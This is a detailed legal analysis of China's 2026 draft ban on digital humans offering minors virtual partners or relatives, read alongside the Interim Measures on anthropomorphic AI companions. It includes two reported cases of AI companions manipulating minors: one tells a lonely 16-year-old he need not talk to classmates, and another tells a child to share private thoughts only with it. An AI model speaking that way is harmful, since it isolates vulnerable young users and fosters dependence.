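# China's 2026 draft ban on virtual intimate relationships between digital humans and minors

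## The draft and the companion rules already in force

On 3 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published draft rules for digital humans, which are virtual figures that look like people and can speak, act or hold a conversation. The draft's full title is the Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services (Draft for Comment). One clause would forbid using digital humans to give anyone under 18 a virtual relative, a virtual partner or another "virtual intimate relationship". It would also forbid digital human services that induce minors to become addicted.

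The draft has no legal force yet. But a week after it appeared, the CAC and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services, which cover AI that maintains an emotional relationship with its users. The Interim Measures contain the same ban on intimate relationships with minors and have bound companies since 15 July 2026.

### The regulator and the rank of its rules

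The CAC coordinates internet policy across the Chinese government and regulates online content. In July 2026 the CAC (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026) published a revised draft of the country's general rules on internet services. Under Article 4 of the draft, the CAC coordinates cybersecurity work and enforces the content rules, the telecommunications authority controls market entry and manages the industry, and the police deal with online crime.

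The lawyers 贾 and 龙 (2026) noted in January, in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, that China had no dedicated AI statute for the CAC to build on. Rules on emotional AI therefore have to draw their authority from other laws. Chinese legislation ranks below the constitution in tiers, with laws passed by the national legislature first, followed by the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Ministries and agencies of similar standing may then issue departmental rules, often called "measures" or "provisions", to carry out what the higher tiers already contain. Most Chinese AI regulation since 2022 sits at this level or lower, according to the overview *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* by 解, 任 and 周 (2026). The Interim Measures are a departmental rule, and the draft would become one. The draft rests on the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and on three sets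 of regulations, one of them on the protection of minors online, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel.

A departmental rule binds companies, but it ranks below laws and State Council regulations. A court reviewing an official penalty must apply those laws and regulations, but it only "refers to" departmental rules. The fines a departmental rule can create are also low. Under a 2021 State Council notice, where no law or regulation yet covers the matter, the limit is 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan if the breach endangers life, health or financial security and has done harm. *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), by Xiangxiang Ma, a partner at the law firm Anjie Broad, summarises Article 24 of the draft as setting exactly these two maximums, so the drafters seem to have gone as high as a departmental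 rule allows.

A draft for comment is a proposal that an agency publishes before it adopts a rule. Anyone may comment by email or post, the agency revises the text, and nobody has to obey it in the meantime. The CAC published its draft rules on deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for media that software generates or alters, in January 2022. Creemers (2022) translated that version as *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*. According to the opening of the finished text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), a CAC executive meeting approved the rules on 3 November 2022, the ministries for industry and public security agreed, and the three agency heads issued them as Order No. 12 on 25 November, with effect from 10 January 2023. The draft on digital humans has no order number and no date of effect.

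### What the draft contains

The draft has 27 articles in five chapters: general provisions, protection of rights, service standards, supervision and legal liability, and supplementary provisions. It came out around the same time as several related rules. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, the lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) group it with the Interim Measures and the procedures for ethical review of AI that ten government departments had issued the day before.

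Much of the draft has nothing to do with children. Ma traces it to cases in which people put others' faces, names or voices online without permission, and many of its provisions address that problem. Anyone using a person's sensitive personal information to model a digital human would need that person's separate consent, and would have to deregister the digital human if the person withdrew consent. A prominent "digital human" label would have to stay visible throughout. The draft would also forbid using a digital human to get past face or voice recognition. Providers would have to monitor risks, keep logs and handle complaints, and those whose services can sway or mobilise public opinion would have to file their algorithms with the authorities.

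Tong Lihua, who directs a legal aid and research centre for young people in Beijing, called the rules protecting minors urgent in a Chinese state radio report, 中国之声's *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务* (2026). Tong said that minors in other countries had become absorbed in virtual partners and that some had killed themselves.

### The clause on minors

The clause belongs to the second chapter, on the protection of rights. The state radio report gives the fullest Chinese wording, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, paraphrases it in English. In plain terms, nobody may offer minors a digital human service that

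- induces them to become addicted;
- provides virtual relatives, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships;
- induces them to spend excessively or to adopt a religion;
- contains information that may lead them to copy unsafe acts, offend against public morality, fall into extreme emotions or pick up bad habits, or that may otherwise affect their physical or mental health.

These items set different tests. Those on addiction, spending and religion require inducement, meaning the service has to push the child towards something. The item on harmful information requires only a possible effect. The item on relationships requires neither, so offering a virtual partner to a 17-year-old would be a breach even if the teenager used the app for ten minutes a week and came to no harm. The Chinese list of relationships ends in 等 (*deng*), "and the like", which makes relatives and partners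 examples of a wider category.

Neither version of the clause has an exception for parents who approve. The draft does require separate consent from a parent or guardian before anyone processes the personal information of a child under 14 to model a figure, generate an image or build a scene. So a mother could agree to a digital human modelled on her 12-year-old son's face, but not to a virtual brother for him.

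The ban would apply to everyone under 18, which is how the Civil Code defines a minor. The age of 14 matters only for certain rules on data and consent. The Civil Code treats 16- and 17-year-olds who live mainly on their own wages as fully able to make contracts, but they are still minors, so the ban would apply to them too.

Reuters summarised the draft more loosely. *China moves to regulate digital humans, bans addictive services for children* (2026), the Reuters story as published by Tuoi Tre News, begins by reporting a ban on services that "could mislead children or fuel addiction". The clause contains no general ban on misleading children. Its closest item concerns information that may lead them to copy unsafe acts. The duty to label digital humans does guard against deception, but it protects users of every age. "Could fuel addiction" is also broader than the Chinese, which uses the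 verb "induce". A service might break the rule as Reuters words it because some teenagers become addicted, whereas the draft would require someone to show that the service induced the addiction. The story accurately reports the other half of the clause, the ban on virtual intimate relationships for those under 18.

### The Interim Measures

The Interim Measures went through the same stage that the draft is in now. The CAC published a first version on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026 (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025). Five agencies jointly issued the final text as Order No. 21 on 10 April, according to the full Japanese translation in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). "Interim" in a Chinese title signals that the agencies expect to revise the rules later, but the rules are no less binding.

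The CAC's December draft covered AI that simulates a human personality and interacts emotionally with people. The final text adds that the interaction must be continuing, and it expressly excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research where no such interaction takes place. It is also stricter on minors, banning intimate relationships outright, whereas the December draft would have allowed emotional companionship with a guardian's consent.

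Duan Zhichao, Wang Yuting and their co-authors at the law firm Han Kun (段 and colleagues, cited above) summarise providers' current duties to minors. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners, virtual relatives or similar intimate relationships. They need a guardian's consent to provide other human-like services to children under 14. They must run a minor mode, a restricted version of the service with time limits, risk reminders and a way to block particular characters, and they must take steps to identify which users are minors. Adults may still have a virtual partner, but even with adults a provider may not flatter users excessively or induce emotional dependence to the point of damaging their real relationships. 郭 (2026) reported this prohibition in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* on the day the rules took effect.

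| | The draft | The Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Proposal; comments closed on 6 May 2026 | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| Issuers | The CAC alone | The CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation |
| Object | Virtual figures with a human appearance, whether a person or a computer drives them | AI services that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in continuing emotional interaction |
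| Intimate relationships with minors | Banned under 18 | Banned under 18 |
| Duty to identify minors | No specific procedure in the published summaries | Providers must take steps to identify minors |

The last row needs a qualification because Digital Policy Alert classes the draft as an "age verification requirement", but its description of the contents includes no procedure for checking anyone's age. A provider could hardly obey the clause without some idea of who is under 18, so the draft may imply the duty that the Interim Measures impose directly.

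On the Han Kun lawyers' reading, the Interim Measures govern how an algorithm deals with people, while the draft governs whose identity it takes on. The two overlap heavily for companion avatars, which are digital humans that companies offer for continuing personal or emotional companionship. For example, an app in which an AI-driven avatar plays a 15-year-old's boyfriend every evening offers continuing emotional interaction and is already unlawful under the Interim Measures, whether the boyfriend has an animated face or exists only as text. It would remain unlawful if the CAC dropped its draft. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) accordingly reported the ban in July as an existing one. By then, several large platforms had announced that they were suspending their AI agent features, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI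 companion bots* (2026).

The draft would matter most for services that the Interim Measures do not cover. The Measures apply only to services that use AI to simulate a person, so they may not cover a performer who uses motion capture to play a child's virtual elder sister. The draft would cover her because its definition includes figures that a real person drives.

### Where the draft stands

By early December 2026 there was no sign that the CAC had adopted the draft. Digital Policy Alert listed it as "processing consultation" after comments closed on 6 May, and the entry was unchanged in July. On 5 August Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, still called it a draft for comment and urged the authorities to bring it into effect soon (陈, 2026, *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*). No final version has appeared in news coverage since then, so the April wording of the minors clause is the only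 one in circulation.

Eight months is not a long wait by the CAC's standards. The Interim Measures took about three and a half months from first draft to final order, and the deep synthesis rules took ten. The delay doesn't mean the CAC has given up, but the clause could still change, as the Interim Measures' provisions on minors did between the first draft and the final order.

Meanwhile, the CAC has proposed the ban a third time. On 18 September it published a draft on minors' internet use, with comments open until 17 October. Xinhua's *China drafts guidelines to strengthen online protection for minors* (2026) called the text a set of guidelines and China Daily's *Draft regulation aims to shield minors online* (2026) called it a draft regulation, so its eventual rank is hard to tell from the English coverage. According to Xinhua, minors should have no access to "virtual intimate relationship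 services", to social networking with strangers, or to services that induce addiction. The ban on intimate relationship services could reach services that neither April text covers, because it does not depend on a human-looking figure or on continuing emotional interaction. The September draft also adds another age limit. Children under 16 could use social networks, and AI services that may affect their cognition, only through a minor mode.

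## Which avatars and which companies are covered

The draft and the Interim Measures ban the same relationships but apply to different products. The draft defines its scope by how a figure looks, while the Interim Measures define theirs by how an AI system behaves towards its user.

### The draft's definition of a digital human

The definition comes in the draft's supplementary provisions, and Huang Chunlin (2026), in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a lawyer's guide for retailers, sets it out in full. A digital human is a virtual digital figure that

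- exists in the non-physical world;
- uses computer graphics, digital image processing, AI or similar technology;
- has a real person or a computation driving it;
- simulates human appearance;
- has features such as a voice, behaviour, the ability to interact or a personality.

A figure has to meet every condition, but most of them exclude very little. It must exist in the non-physical world, which excludes dolls and robots. AI is only one of the technologies listed, so a hand-animated 3D character also qualifies. Huang explains that a human performer usually drives the figure through motion capture and voice mapping, which transfer movement and speech in real time. Other figures follow a model's output or preset logic, so a character that only plays out a written script seems to qualify too. The final condition joins its features with "or", so one is presumably enough. Huang also lists digital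 humans that cannot interact, which companies use for one-way display.

Most of the hard cases depend on appearance. A companion with only text or a voice has no appearance. Cartoon people probably count, since Huang's classification includes cartoon figures as well as figures modelled on real people. Cartoon animals are harder to classify. A fox that stands upright, wears a school uniform and smiles with a human mouth could count, because it simulates some of a person's appearance and the definition sets no minimum. A talking fox that walks on four legs probably falls outside the definition.

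It is also unclear whether still pictures count. For example, a chat app might show a portrait of a young man above the messages. The portrait looks human and the character has a personality, but the picture never moves or speaks. If the CAC treated the portrait and the chatbot as one figure, adding a profile picture would make a text companion a digital human.

To be covered, an avatar must also be part of an online service. Digital Policy Alert describes the draft as applying to organisations and individuals that use digital humans to provide internet information services to the public in China. A game that runs entirely offline would probably not be covered.

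### The Interim Measures' definition of human-like interaction

The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in China that combine AI, a simulated human personality and continuing emotional interaction. Article 2, in シティユーワ法律事務所's translation, gives emotional care, companionship and support as examples and covers text, images, audio and video, so a service can qualify without a face. Because the service must simulate a human personality, a cartoon cat that asks about a child's day probably qualifies, but it is doubtful that a robot cat that only purrs does.

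Coverage depends heavily on the word "continuing", which the CAC's December draft lacked. While the draft was open for comment, Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that its effect would depend on whether it covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text comes closer to covering only companions. 段 and colleagues at Han Kun use continuity to distinguish long-term emotional companionship from a single exchange with a customer service bot, which is outside the rules. The Measures don't say how many days or messages make an interaction continuing.

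The exclusion of customer service, education and similar tools adds little, because it covers only services without continuing emotional interaction, which the definition already leaves out. It may reassure ordinary software companies, but it doesn't exempt a product just because it is marketed as a tutor. If a lonely pupil spends half of every evening getting comfort from a maths tutoring app, the Measures probably apply to the app.

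General-purpose chatbots are the hardest to classify. A company may offer one for homework and web searches, and a 16-year-old may use it to role-play a relationship with a boyfriend every night. The definition has no test of a product's main purpose, so offering the chatbot for homework doesn't by itself exempt the company. The company could still argue that it provides a question-answering tool and that the user created the relationship, and the wording doesn't settle whether that argument would succeed.

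Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, consider "emotional interaction" too abstract. The two Xiamen University scholars worry that regulators will sweep in low-risk tools, which would raise companies' costs and leave less attention for the services that foster dependence. They suggest looking for four signs, not all of which need be present:

- the system holds a connected series of conversations with the same user;
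- it adapts its replies to that user's history or preferences;
- its replies go beyond the task, into comforting the user or keeping up the relationship;
- the service exists mainly to build something like a human relationship.

They would also rewrite Article 2 to cover services whose main function or feature is to establish, maintain or strengthen a continuing emotional relationship. They would list as examples AI pets, virtual idols and digital humans that form lasting emotional bonds with users.

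This would settle the doubt about AI pets but create other gaps. A "main function" test would help the company whose homework chatbot had come to act as a boyfriend. Dong and Wang would also exclude AI characters in games if their conversation stays within the plot, gameplay and setting and avoids high-risk subjects such as mental health and self-harm. California's law on companion chatbots has a similar exception. In a romance game, however, the relationship is the plot, so an AI boyfriend that kept to the story could fall outside the ban on virtual partners.

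Lawyers also disagree about foreign companies. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) concludes that the Interim Measures probably do not cover offshore providers, because China's rules on generative AI expressly apply to foreign providers and the Interim Measures do not mention them. But 贾 and 龙 thought that similar wording in the December draft, about services offered to the public in China, could include services supplied from abroad. The draft on digital humans also refers to the public in China, so the same question applies to it.

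### Eight services under both definitions

The table applies the two definitions to the same services. "Yes" means only that the rules apply to the service. A virtual tutor, for example, may fall under the draft and still be lawful, because the ban concerns intimate relationships.

| Service | Does the draft apply? | Do the Interim Measures apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only companion chatbot | No; uncertain if a human portrait accompanies the text | Yes |
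| Voice-only companion | No | Yes |
| AI cartoon animal that chats with a child every day | Uncertain; depends on how human it looks | Probably, if it talks and behaves like a person |
| 3D AI girlfriend | Yes | Yes |
| Streamer behind a human-looking motion-capture avatar | Yes | No; uncertain if AI writes some of the replies |
| Scripted character in an online romance game | Yes, if it looks human | Probably not; probably yes if AI generates the dialogue |
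| Virtual tutor with a human figure | Yes | Only if it offers continuing emotional interaction |
| AI toy | No; uncertain if a human face appears on a screen | Yes, if it keeps up an emotional relationship |

The draft would extend the ban mainly to figures that have a person or a fixed script behind them. For example, a streamer's software may use AI to track her face, but she supplies the personality herself. Some of these figures are already regulated. According to 解, 任 and 周, the deep synthesis rules have covered software that generates virtual figures, including virtual idol apps, since 2023. The clause on minors would add to the existing rules for those services.

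The draft would not cover text-only or voice-only companions. 段 and colleagues argue, without data, that a companion without a concrete form often attracts more emotional projection, because a face and a body limit what the user can imagine. If they are right, appearance is a poor guide to emotional risk. The omission matters little for AI companions, because the Interim Measures already apply to them. But neither the draft nor the Interim Measures would cover someone paid to text a teenager as her boyfriend without using AI or an avatar.

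AI toys may have to satisfy more than these two sets of rules. The Han Kun lawyers treat children's companion toys as "embodied" AI, meaning AI with a physical body, and point to separate national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI. These standards address dangers that a phone app doesn't pose, such as a moving machine hitting a child. The lawyers advise companies to start from the product and check every set of rules that might apply, since a talking toy with a face on its screen could fall under several.

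The same lawyers say that the draft governs identity and the Interim Measures govern interaction. They use "identity" to mean whether users will take a figure for a specific person, such as a celebrity or a dead relative. This fits most of the draft, including its rules on the use of faces and voices, the dead, and well-known stage names and online names. It doesn't fit the clause on minors very well, because offering a 15-year-old a 3D boyfriend would be a breach even if a company invented the character from scratch and it isn't based on a real person.

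### The four roles in the draft

The draft assigns duties to four kinds of participant. Ma gives the definitions of the first three, and Huang adds examples of the fourth.

- **Service providers** offer digital human services to the public, for example through an app for making avatars.
- **Technical supporters** supply the technology underneath, such as AI models, speech synthesis or motion capture.
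- **Service users** use a digital human service to produce, reproduce or publish information.
- **Distribution platforms** carry the result to an audience. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, is one.

A "service user" is anyone who publishes content using a digital human, such as a brand, a marketing agency or a streamer. Despite the name, teenagers who chat with an avatar aren't service users unless they also publish with one, for example by making a digital human and posting videos of it. Yu Xun, a law professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, told Chinese state radio that the draft treats users as sharing responsibility because any ordinary person can now create and publish a digital human.

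The line between providers and service users is not entirely clear either. Ma counts a business that deploys virtual customer service staff as a provider. Huang mostly treats brands as service users, although a retailer can also be a provider.

### Who would answer for a virtual boyfriend

An invented example shows how the roles might work. A technology company licenses a language model and an animation engine to an app company, whose customers use the app to design 3D characters. A small studio uses it to create Lin, a devoted boyfriend aged 20, and publishes the character on a video platform where fans can talk to it. One fan is 15 and talks to Lin every night.

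The clause on minors, as state radio reported it, forbids providing such a relationship but doesn't specify whom it applies to. The studio, as the service user, is the most obvious party responsible for a breach, since it designed the boyfriend and offered it to the public. The app company is a service provider, and if Lin's replies come from its servers, it arguably provides the relationship too. Even if they don't, the app company would have to act once it discovered the breach. According to Ma, providers would have to respond to illegal activity with measures such as issuing warnings, restricting features or ending the service. If the risk was serious, they would have to suspend or end the service at once and deregister the digital human.

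The video platform would share the duty to keep a "digital human" label on display, and Chen Bing describes platforms as gatekeepers that must block unlawful content promptly. The technology company has the least direct connection to Lin, and the published summaries give little reason to hold it directly responsible for her. It may have to file its algorithms with the authorities, and its contract with the app company would have to divide responsibility for content and data.

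Chen reads the draft as placing final responsibility on whoever actually controls the avatar. In this example, control is split between the studio, which wrote Lin's personality, and the app company, which can change the model or switch it off. Both could therefore be responsible under Chen's reading. If a single company had built the app and created Lin, the problem would largely disappear.

Under the Interim Measures, the ban in Article 14 applies only to the "provider", which the final text doesn't define. The December draft defined it as an organisation or individual that uses AI to provide human-like interactive services, but this wouldn't have helped much with Lin, because the studio and the app company could each say that the other was the provider. Article 25 also requires app stores to check an app's safety assessment and filings. If the app breaks the rules, they must refuse to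 list it, attach a warning, or suspend or remove it.

### Objections to the division of duties

Ma objects that the draft gives providers, technical supporters and service users broadly similar duties, with too little regard for a company's size, number of users or level of risk. Large platforms already have review teams and monitoring software, while a small company might struggle to pay for them. Ma would prefer something like the European Union's Digital Services Act, which imposes heavier duties on platforms with more users and influence. Ma would also give technical supporters with no direct contact with the public different duties from providers, and give individuals making avatars for personal projects lighter duties than commercial services.

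Chen takes almost the opposite view and praises the draft for giving each role its own precise duties. The published descriptions mostly support Ma on providers and service users. Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* reports that both would have to monitor risks, run anti-addiction mechanisms and keep logs. Li (2026), in *Draft rules to regulate digital human services*, likewise describes service users' responsibilities as similar to providers'. An amateur who posts clips of a digital human could therefore face much the same duties as the company behind the app. The draft makes some allowance for size by requiring only that staff and technical capacity match the scale of the operation. Ma's complaint is less convincing for technical supporters, because these summaries list fewer duties for them.

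The Interim Measures don't exempt small companies either. Article 22 requires a provider to carry out a safety assessment whenever it launches a human-like interactive service, however few people use it. A provider must also carry one out when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

Dong and Wang criticise the Interim Measures for failing to separate companies that serve the public directly from those that only supply models or other technology. They note that Article 11, on training data, might apply to model suppliers, who often don't know what their customers will build. They propose making a supplier's liability depend on what it knows and can control. In the example of Lin, the technology company would normally owe only general duties, such as using lawful training data and keeping its model secure. If it knew, or should have known, that the app was offering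 virtual boyfriends to teenagers and kept supplying the model without reasonable limits, it would be liable to the extent of its fault.

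## What counts as a virtual intimate relationship

Once the draft or the Interim Measures apply to an avatar, whether a minor may use it depends largely on its role. A virtual mother is clearly unlawful and a maths tutor is usually fine, but the wording is much less clear about roles in between, such as best friends, pets and pop idols.

In Chinese, the two examples in the ban are 虚拟亲属 (*xuni qinshu*, virtual relatives) and 虚拟伴侣 (*xuni banlü*, virtual partners). The general category, 虚拟亲密关系 (*xuni qinmi guanxi*, virtual intimate relationships), follows 等 ("and the like").

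None of the 32 articles in シティユーワ法律事務所's translation of the Interim Measures defines these terms. Published summaries of the draft explain what a digital human is, but not what an intimate relationship is. The September draft on minors' internet use, 国家互联网信息办公室's *国务院关于保障未成年人健康安全使用网络的规定（征求意见稿）* (2026), repeats the phrase in Article 4 but doesn't explain it there. Its title presents it as State Council provisions, so it would outrank both April texts. The CAC doesn't appear to have published a question-and-answer document on the phrase. Beijing's market regulator has drafted a local standard for digital humans, *信息安全 虚拟数字人安全技术要求*, which has a chapter of definitions, but it covers technical security, and a local standard couldn't settle the meaning of a national rule.

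"Relatives" is the easiest term to define. The Civil Code defines *qinshu* as spouses, blood relatives and relatives by marriage, so a virtual aunt or stepbrother counts as well as a mother. The Code doesn't define *banlü*, but in everyday Chinese it means a spouse, boyfriend or girlfriend. *Qinmi*, which means close or intimate, is harder to define because people use it for good friends as well as couples, although the set phrase *qinmi guanxi* often refers to romance.

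### A narrow and a broad reading

On a narrow reading, the general category adds only relationships that resemble family or romance, such as those with a fiancé, a foster mother, or a character who flirts constantly but never calls himself a boyfriend. On a broad reading, it adds any sufficiently close simulated bond, including friendship.

The narrow reading fits the text better. In 2004 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance for administrative cases saying that lists ending in 等 are open, but only to matters similar to those listed. Friendship would have been an obvious example to include if the agencies had wanted to ban it.

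The structure of Article 14 of the Interim Measures also supports the narrow reading. The article bans intimate relationships with all minors, then requires a guardian's consent before a company provides "other" human-like services to a child under 14. But the Measures define all these services as involving continuing emotional interaction, so if any close emotional bond were an intimate relationship, parents would have very little left to consent to. Article 6 also encourages companies to expand into "child-oriented care", as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) translates it, which would be odd if children could have no close bond with an AI character at all. 钟 (2026), in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, published in the overseas edition of the People's Daily, likewise denies that the Measures take a one-size-fits-all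 approach to minors.

One argument for the broad reading comes from the two examples. A grandmother and a boyfriend play very different roles, but both offer emotional closeness, and so can a best friend. The purpose of the Measures also gives the broad reading some support. Article 10 forbids companies to make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of their service, and an artificial friend could do both.

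Xin Yanyan, deputy secretary-general of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, describes intimacy in a way that would fit the broad reading. In the Legal Affairs Reference interview *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Xin traces artificial intimacy to users sharing their feelings with an AI over time and warns that they may come to see it as a perfect confidant. A user could see an AI that way without treating it as family or a romantic partner. But the interviewer asks why young people treat chatbots as objects of "friendship or even intimate relationships", which implies that intimacy goes beyond friendship.

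English translations do little to clarify the term. CGTN summarised the draft as banning "emotionally intimate relationships", which sounds broad, but the Chinese text has no equivalent of "emotionally". GMT8 Press' *The National Internet Information Office seeks opinions* uses "other virtual intimate relationships", which is closer to the Chinese.

The narrow reading is probably correct, as long as regulators judge a character by how it behaves and ignore its label, so that a "classmate" who declares love and demands fidelity counts as a virtual partner. The worry behind the broad reading is real, but the rule in Article 8 against inducing dependence that damages users' real relationships already applies to artificial friends.

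### Sexual content and emotional support

The ban on intimate relationships is separate from the rules on sexual content. Article 8 already forbids obscene and pornographic material for users of every age, so a ban limited to sexual relationships would add little. The ban also covers virtual relatives. If an app gave a ten-year-old a virtual mother who asked about school, read a story and said goodnight, the character would be unlawful on both readings, even though nothing in the conversation was unsuitable for a child. Conversely, a virtual physics tutor that produced a pornographic passage would break Article 8 without having an intimate relationship with the pupil.

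Emotional support alone doesn't make a relationship intimate either. The Measures require a minor mode, which would have little purpose if they banned every emotionally supportive service for minors. Article 13 even requires providers to promptly generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help when a user shows extreme emotions. A friendly study helper that reassures a 15-year-old before an exam does something similar on a smaller scale.

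At least one company seems to have drawn this distinction. When a reporter tested the companion app MoMood on 14 July, it had removed the companions from its minor mode, leaving users under 18 a choice of only English practice or emotional counselling, according to 冯 (2026), in *拟人化互动服务之变*.

### Friends, tutors, pets and idols

The table assumes that the user is under 18 and that the draft or the Interim Measures apply to the service. "Allowed" means only that the ban on intimate relationships doesn't apply.

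| Character | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Best friend | Allowed | Banned |
| Confidant who remembers everything | Allowed, within the limits of Article 8 | Banned |
| "Older sister" tutor | Allowed if "sister" is only a form of address | Banned if the bond becomes close |
| Virtual pet | Allowed | Banned if the product is built around a close bond |
| Idol who sends affectionate messages | Allowed unless the messages are romantic | Probably banned if the messages are personal |
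| Romance-game character | Banned | Banned |
| Avatar of a dead parent | Banned | Banned |

Companies have treated friendship differently from romance, in ways that fit the narrow reading. In the minor mode of the companion app Xingye, users can enter a library scene and make friends with a top student, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026). In *初中生4个账号养“恋人”，情绪搭子“降智”像在收割，实测AI情感陪伴App* (2026), from the Guangzhou news service 羊城派, a ninth-grader says the app she used showed her mostly romances in adult mode and friendship stories in minor mode.

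Maoxiang, a companion app owned by ByteDance, allows much less. Its minor mode offers only four tutors, for physics, English, classical Chinese and general homework, according to *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, an article in the American law and policy journal Just Security. EVE, another companion app, accepts only adults. These choices don't prove that either company thinks the law bans artificial friends, because four tutors are much easier to supervise than hundreds of characters, and a company that admits only adults doesn't need to decide what friendship means.

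The **confidant** is the hardest case for the narrow reading. 邹 and 刘 (2026), in *为什么一些孩子觉得AI“更懂我”*, describe a 16-year-old boy with few friends who talked to an AI for more than three hours a day. He liked that it remembered every topic they had discussed. At about 2 a.m. one night, it told him that he needn't talk to his classmates because they didn't understand him, and that it would always be there. The AI never claimed to be his brother or partner, so on the narrow reading this wasn't an intimate relationship. The company might still have breached Article 8 if the Measures had been in force, because the messages discouraged him from talking to real people. The AI's memory alone proves little, since a good tutor also needs to remember what a pupil finds difficult.

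The **older sister** is hard to classify partly because Chinese children often call an unrelated young woman *jiejie*, "older sister", out of politeness. A tutor whom pupils call Sister Lin isn't playing a relative if she only teaches algebra. But if she talks about "our parents" and promises to look after a pupil as her little brother, she is playing a family member, which is forbidden under both readings. "Older brother" can also suggest romance. Beijing Daily found many characters described as older brothers, guardians or family members under romance tags.

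Some apps have been more lenient about sibling roles than parental ones. Just before the Interim Measures took effect, Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互* (2026) reported a test of ten apps' minor modes. Characters in at least two of them refused to be the tester's AI father or mother but immediately agreed to be an older brother or sister. The Civil Code gives no basis for this distinction, because it counts siblings as close relatives. Maoxiang was more permissive at the time than its later list of tutors suggests. One of its characters agreed to be the tester's father and told the child to share private thoughts only with him from then on.

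A **virtual pet** is neither a relative nor a partner, and many wouldn't simulate a person closely enough for either set of rules to apply. A talking kitten that calls the child "Mummy" is harder to classify, because this is literally a family relationship but also how people play with pets and dolls. A regulator who applied the ban to the kitten would have to explain why such make-believe resembles having a virtual mother.

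An idol might send every fan the same message, "Sleep well, I miss you." The message is affectionate, but it would be a stretch to call it a relationship with any particular fan. That changes if the idol replies to a girl by name, remembers her birthday and presents himself as her boyfriend. Fans can also create the romance themselves. 黄晓颖 (2026), in *在另个次元说爱你*, interviewed a social worker who regards HiMERU, a fictional member of an idol group, as her boyfriend. If a 16-year-old felt the same way, her feelings alone wouldn't show that the company behind him had offered her a partner.

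**Romance games** come much closer to offering a virtual intimate relationship. In Chinese otome games, a female player sees the story in the first person and develops a relationship with one or more male characters. 黄晓颖 reports that at least several million young people have played them since the first big domestic hit in 2017. One 21-year-old player valued the stability of her relationship with a painter character who was there whenever she logged in. Ding Yu, a sociologist at Sun Yat-sen University who studied players for five years, sometimes left a game's companion mode running while working late.

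A games company could reply that it sells a story, as a publisher of romantic novels does. That is a fair argument for a game with a fixed plot whose heroine has her own name and history. It is less convincing when the character speaks directly to the player, keeps her company while she works and commiserates about her job, because those features make him a partner on both readings. The draft also applies to scripted characters that look human, so it could make much of the genre unavailable to 17-year-olds, a large consequence that is not stated in the minors clause.

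### An avatar of a child's dead parent

A father might ask a company to build an avatar of his nine-year-old daughter's dead mother from old photographs and voice messages. Sixth Tone reports that people in China have already used AI to recreate dead relatives with customised voices and personalities. According to 段 and colleagues, the draft has rules on using the likeness of the dead, so its drafters evidently expected companies to make some avatars of this kind.

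For the girl, however, the avatar would be a virtual relative. The company might argue that the avatar commemorates a real relationship rather than creating a virtual one. That argument might work if the avatar only replays the mother's own recordings, but it is weak if the avatar answers the girl's questions every evening, because it is acting as her mother in the present.

The father's consent wouldn't help under Article 14, which allows consent only for other kinds of service. The September draft has no exception for families either. One item includes an exception that would let minors aged 16 or over who live mainly on their own earnings use social networks to meet strangers, but the next item in the same article, on intimate relationships, has no exception.

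There is a reasonable case for adding an exception. The family asked for the avatar, and the girl already had a relationship with her mother, so the company didn't invent one to keep a lonely child on its app. Her father knows her better than a regulator does. He and her 18-year-old brother could lawfully use the same avatar, and she would probably overhear them. The agencies could also keep the exception small, for example by allowing a few farewell conversations with a grief counsellor present.

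One argument against it is that the father is grieving too and may not be the best judge of what his daughter needs. A nine-year-old might find it harder to accept that her mother is dead if her mother seems to answer every night. The avatar would also say things the mother never said, and the girl might give them the same authority as her mother's own words. She could also lose the avatar, and grieve for her mother again, because a company changed its product. When Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, closed their customised characters in July, some users mourned the loss of characters modelled on dead relatives or partners, according to Just Security. A general exception would also be easy to abuse, since a companion app could offer to turn any family photograph into a virtual parent and do little to check whether the real parent had died.

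A small exception for supervised conversations with a fixed end would address most of these objections, though not the worry about invented words. Allowing a permanent digital mother on a child's phone would be much harder to justify. The agencies would have to write either exception themselves, because a company can't safely infer one from the current draft.

### When a company "provides" the relationship

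The ban applies to a company only if it "provides" (提供, *tigong*) the relationship. Dong and Wang raise a doubt about model suppliers, but the word is unclear even when one company runs everything, because an intimate relationship can begin in several ways.

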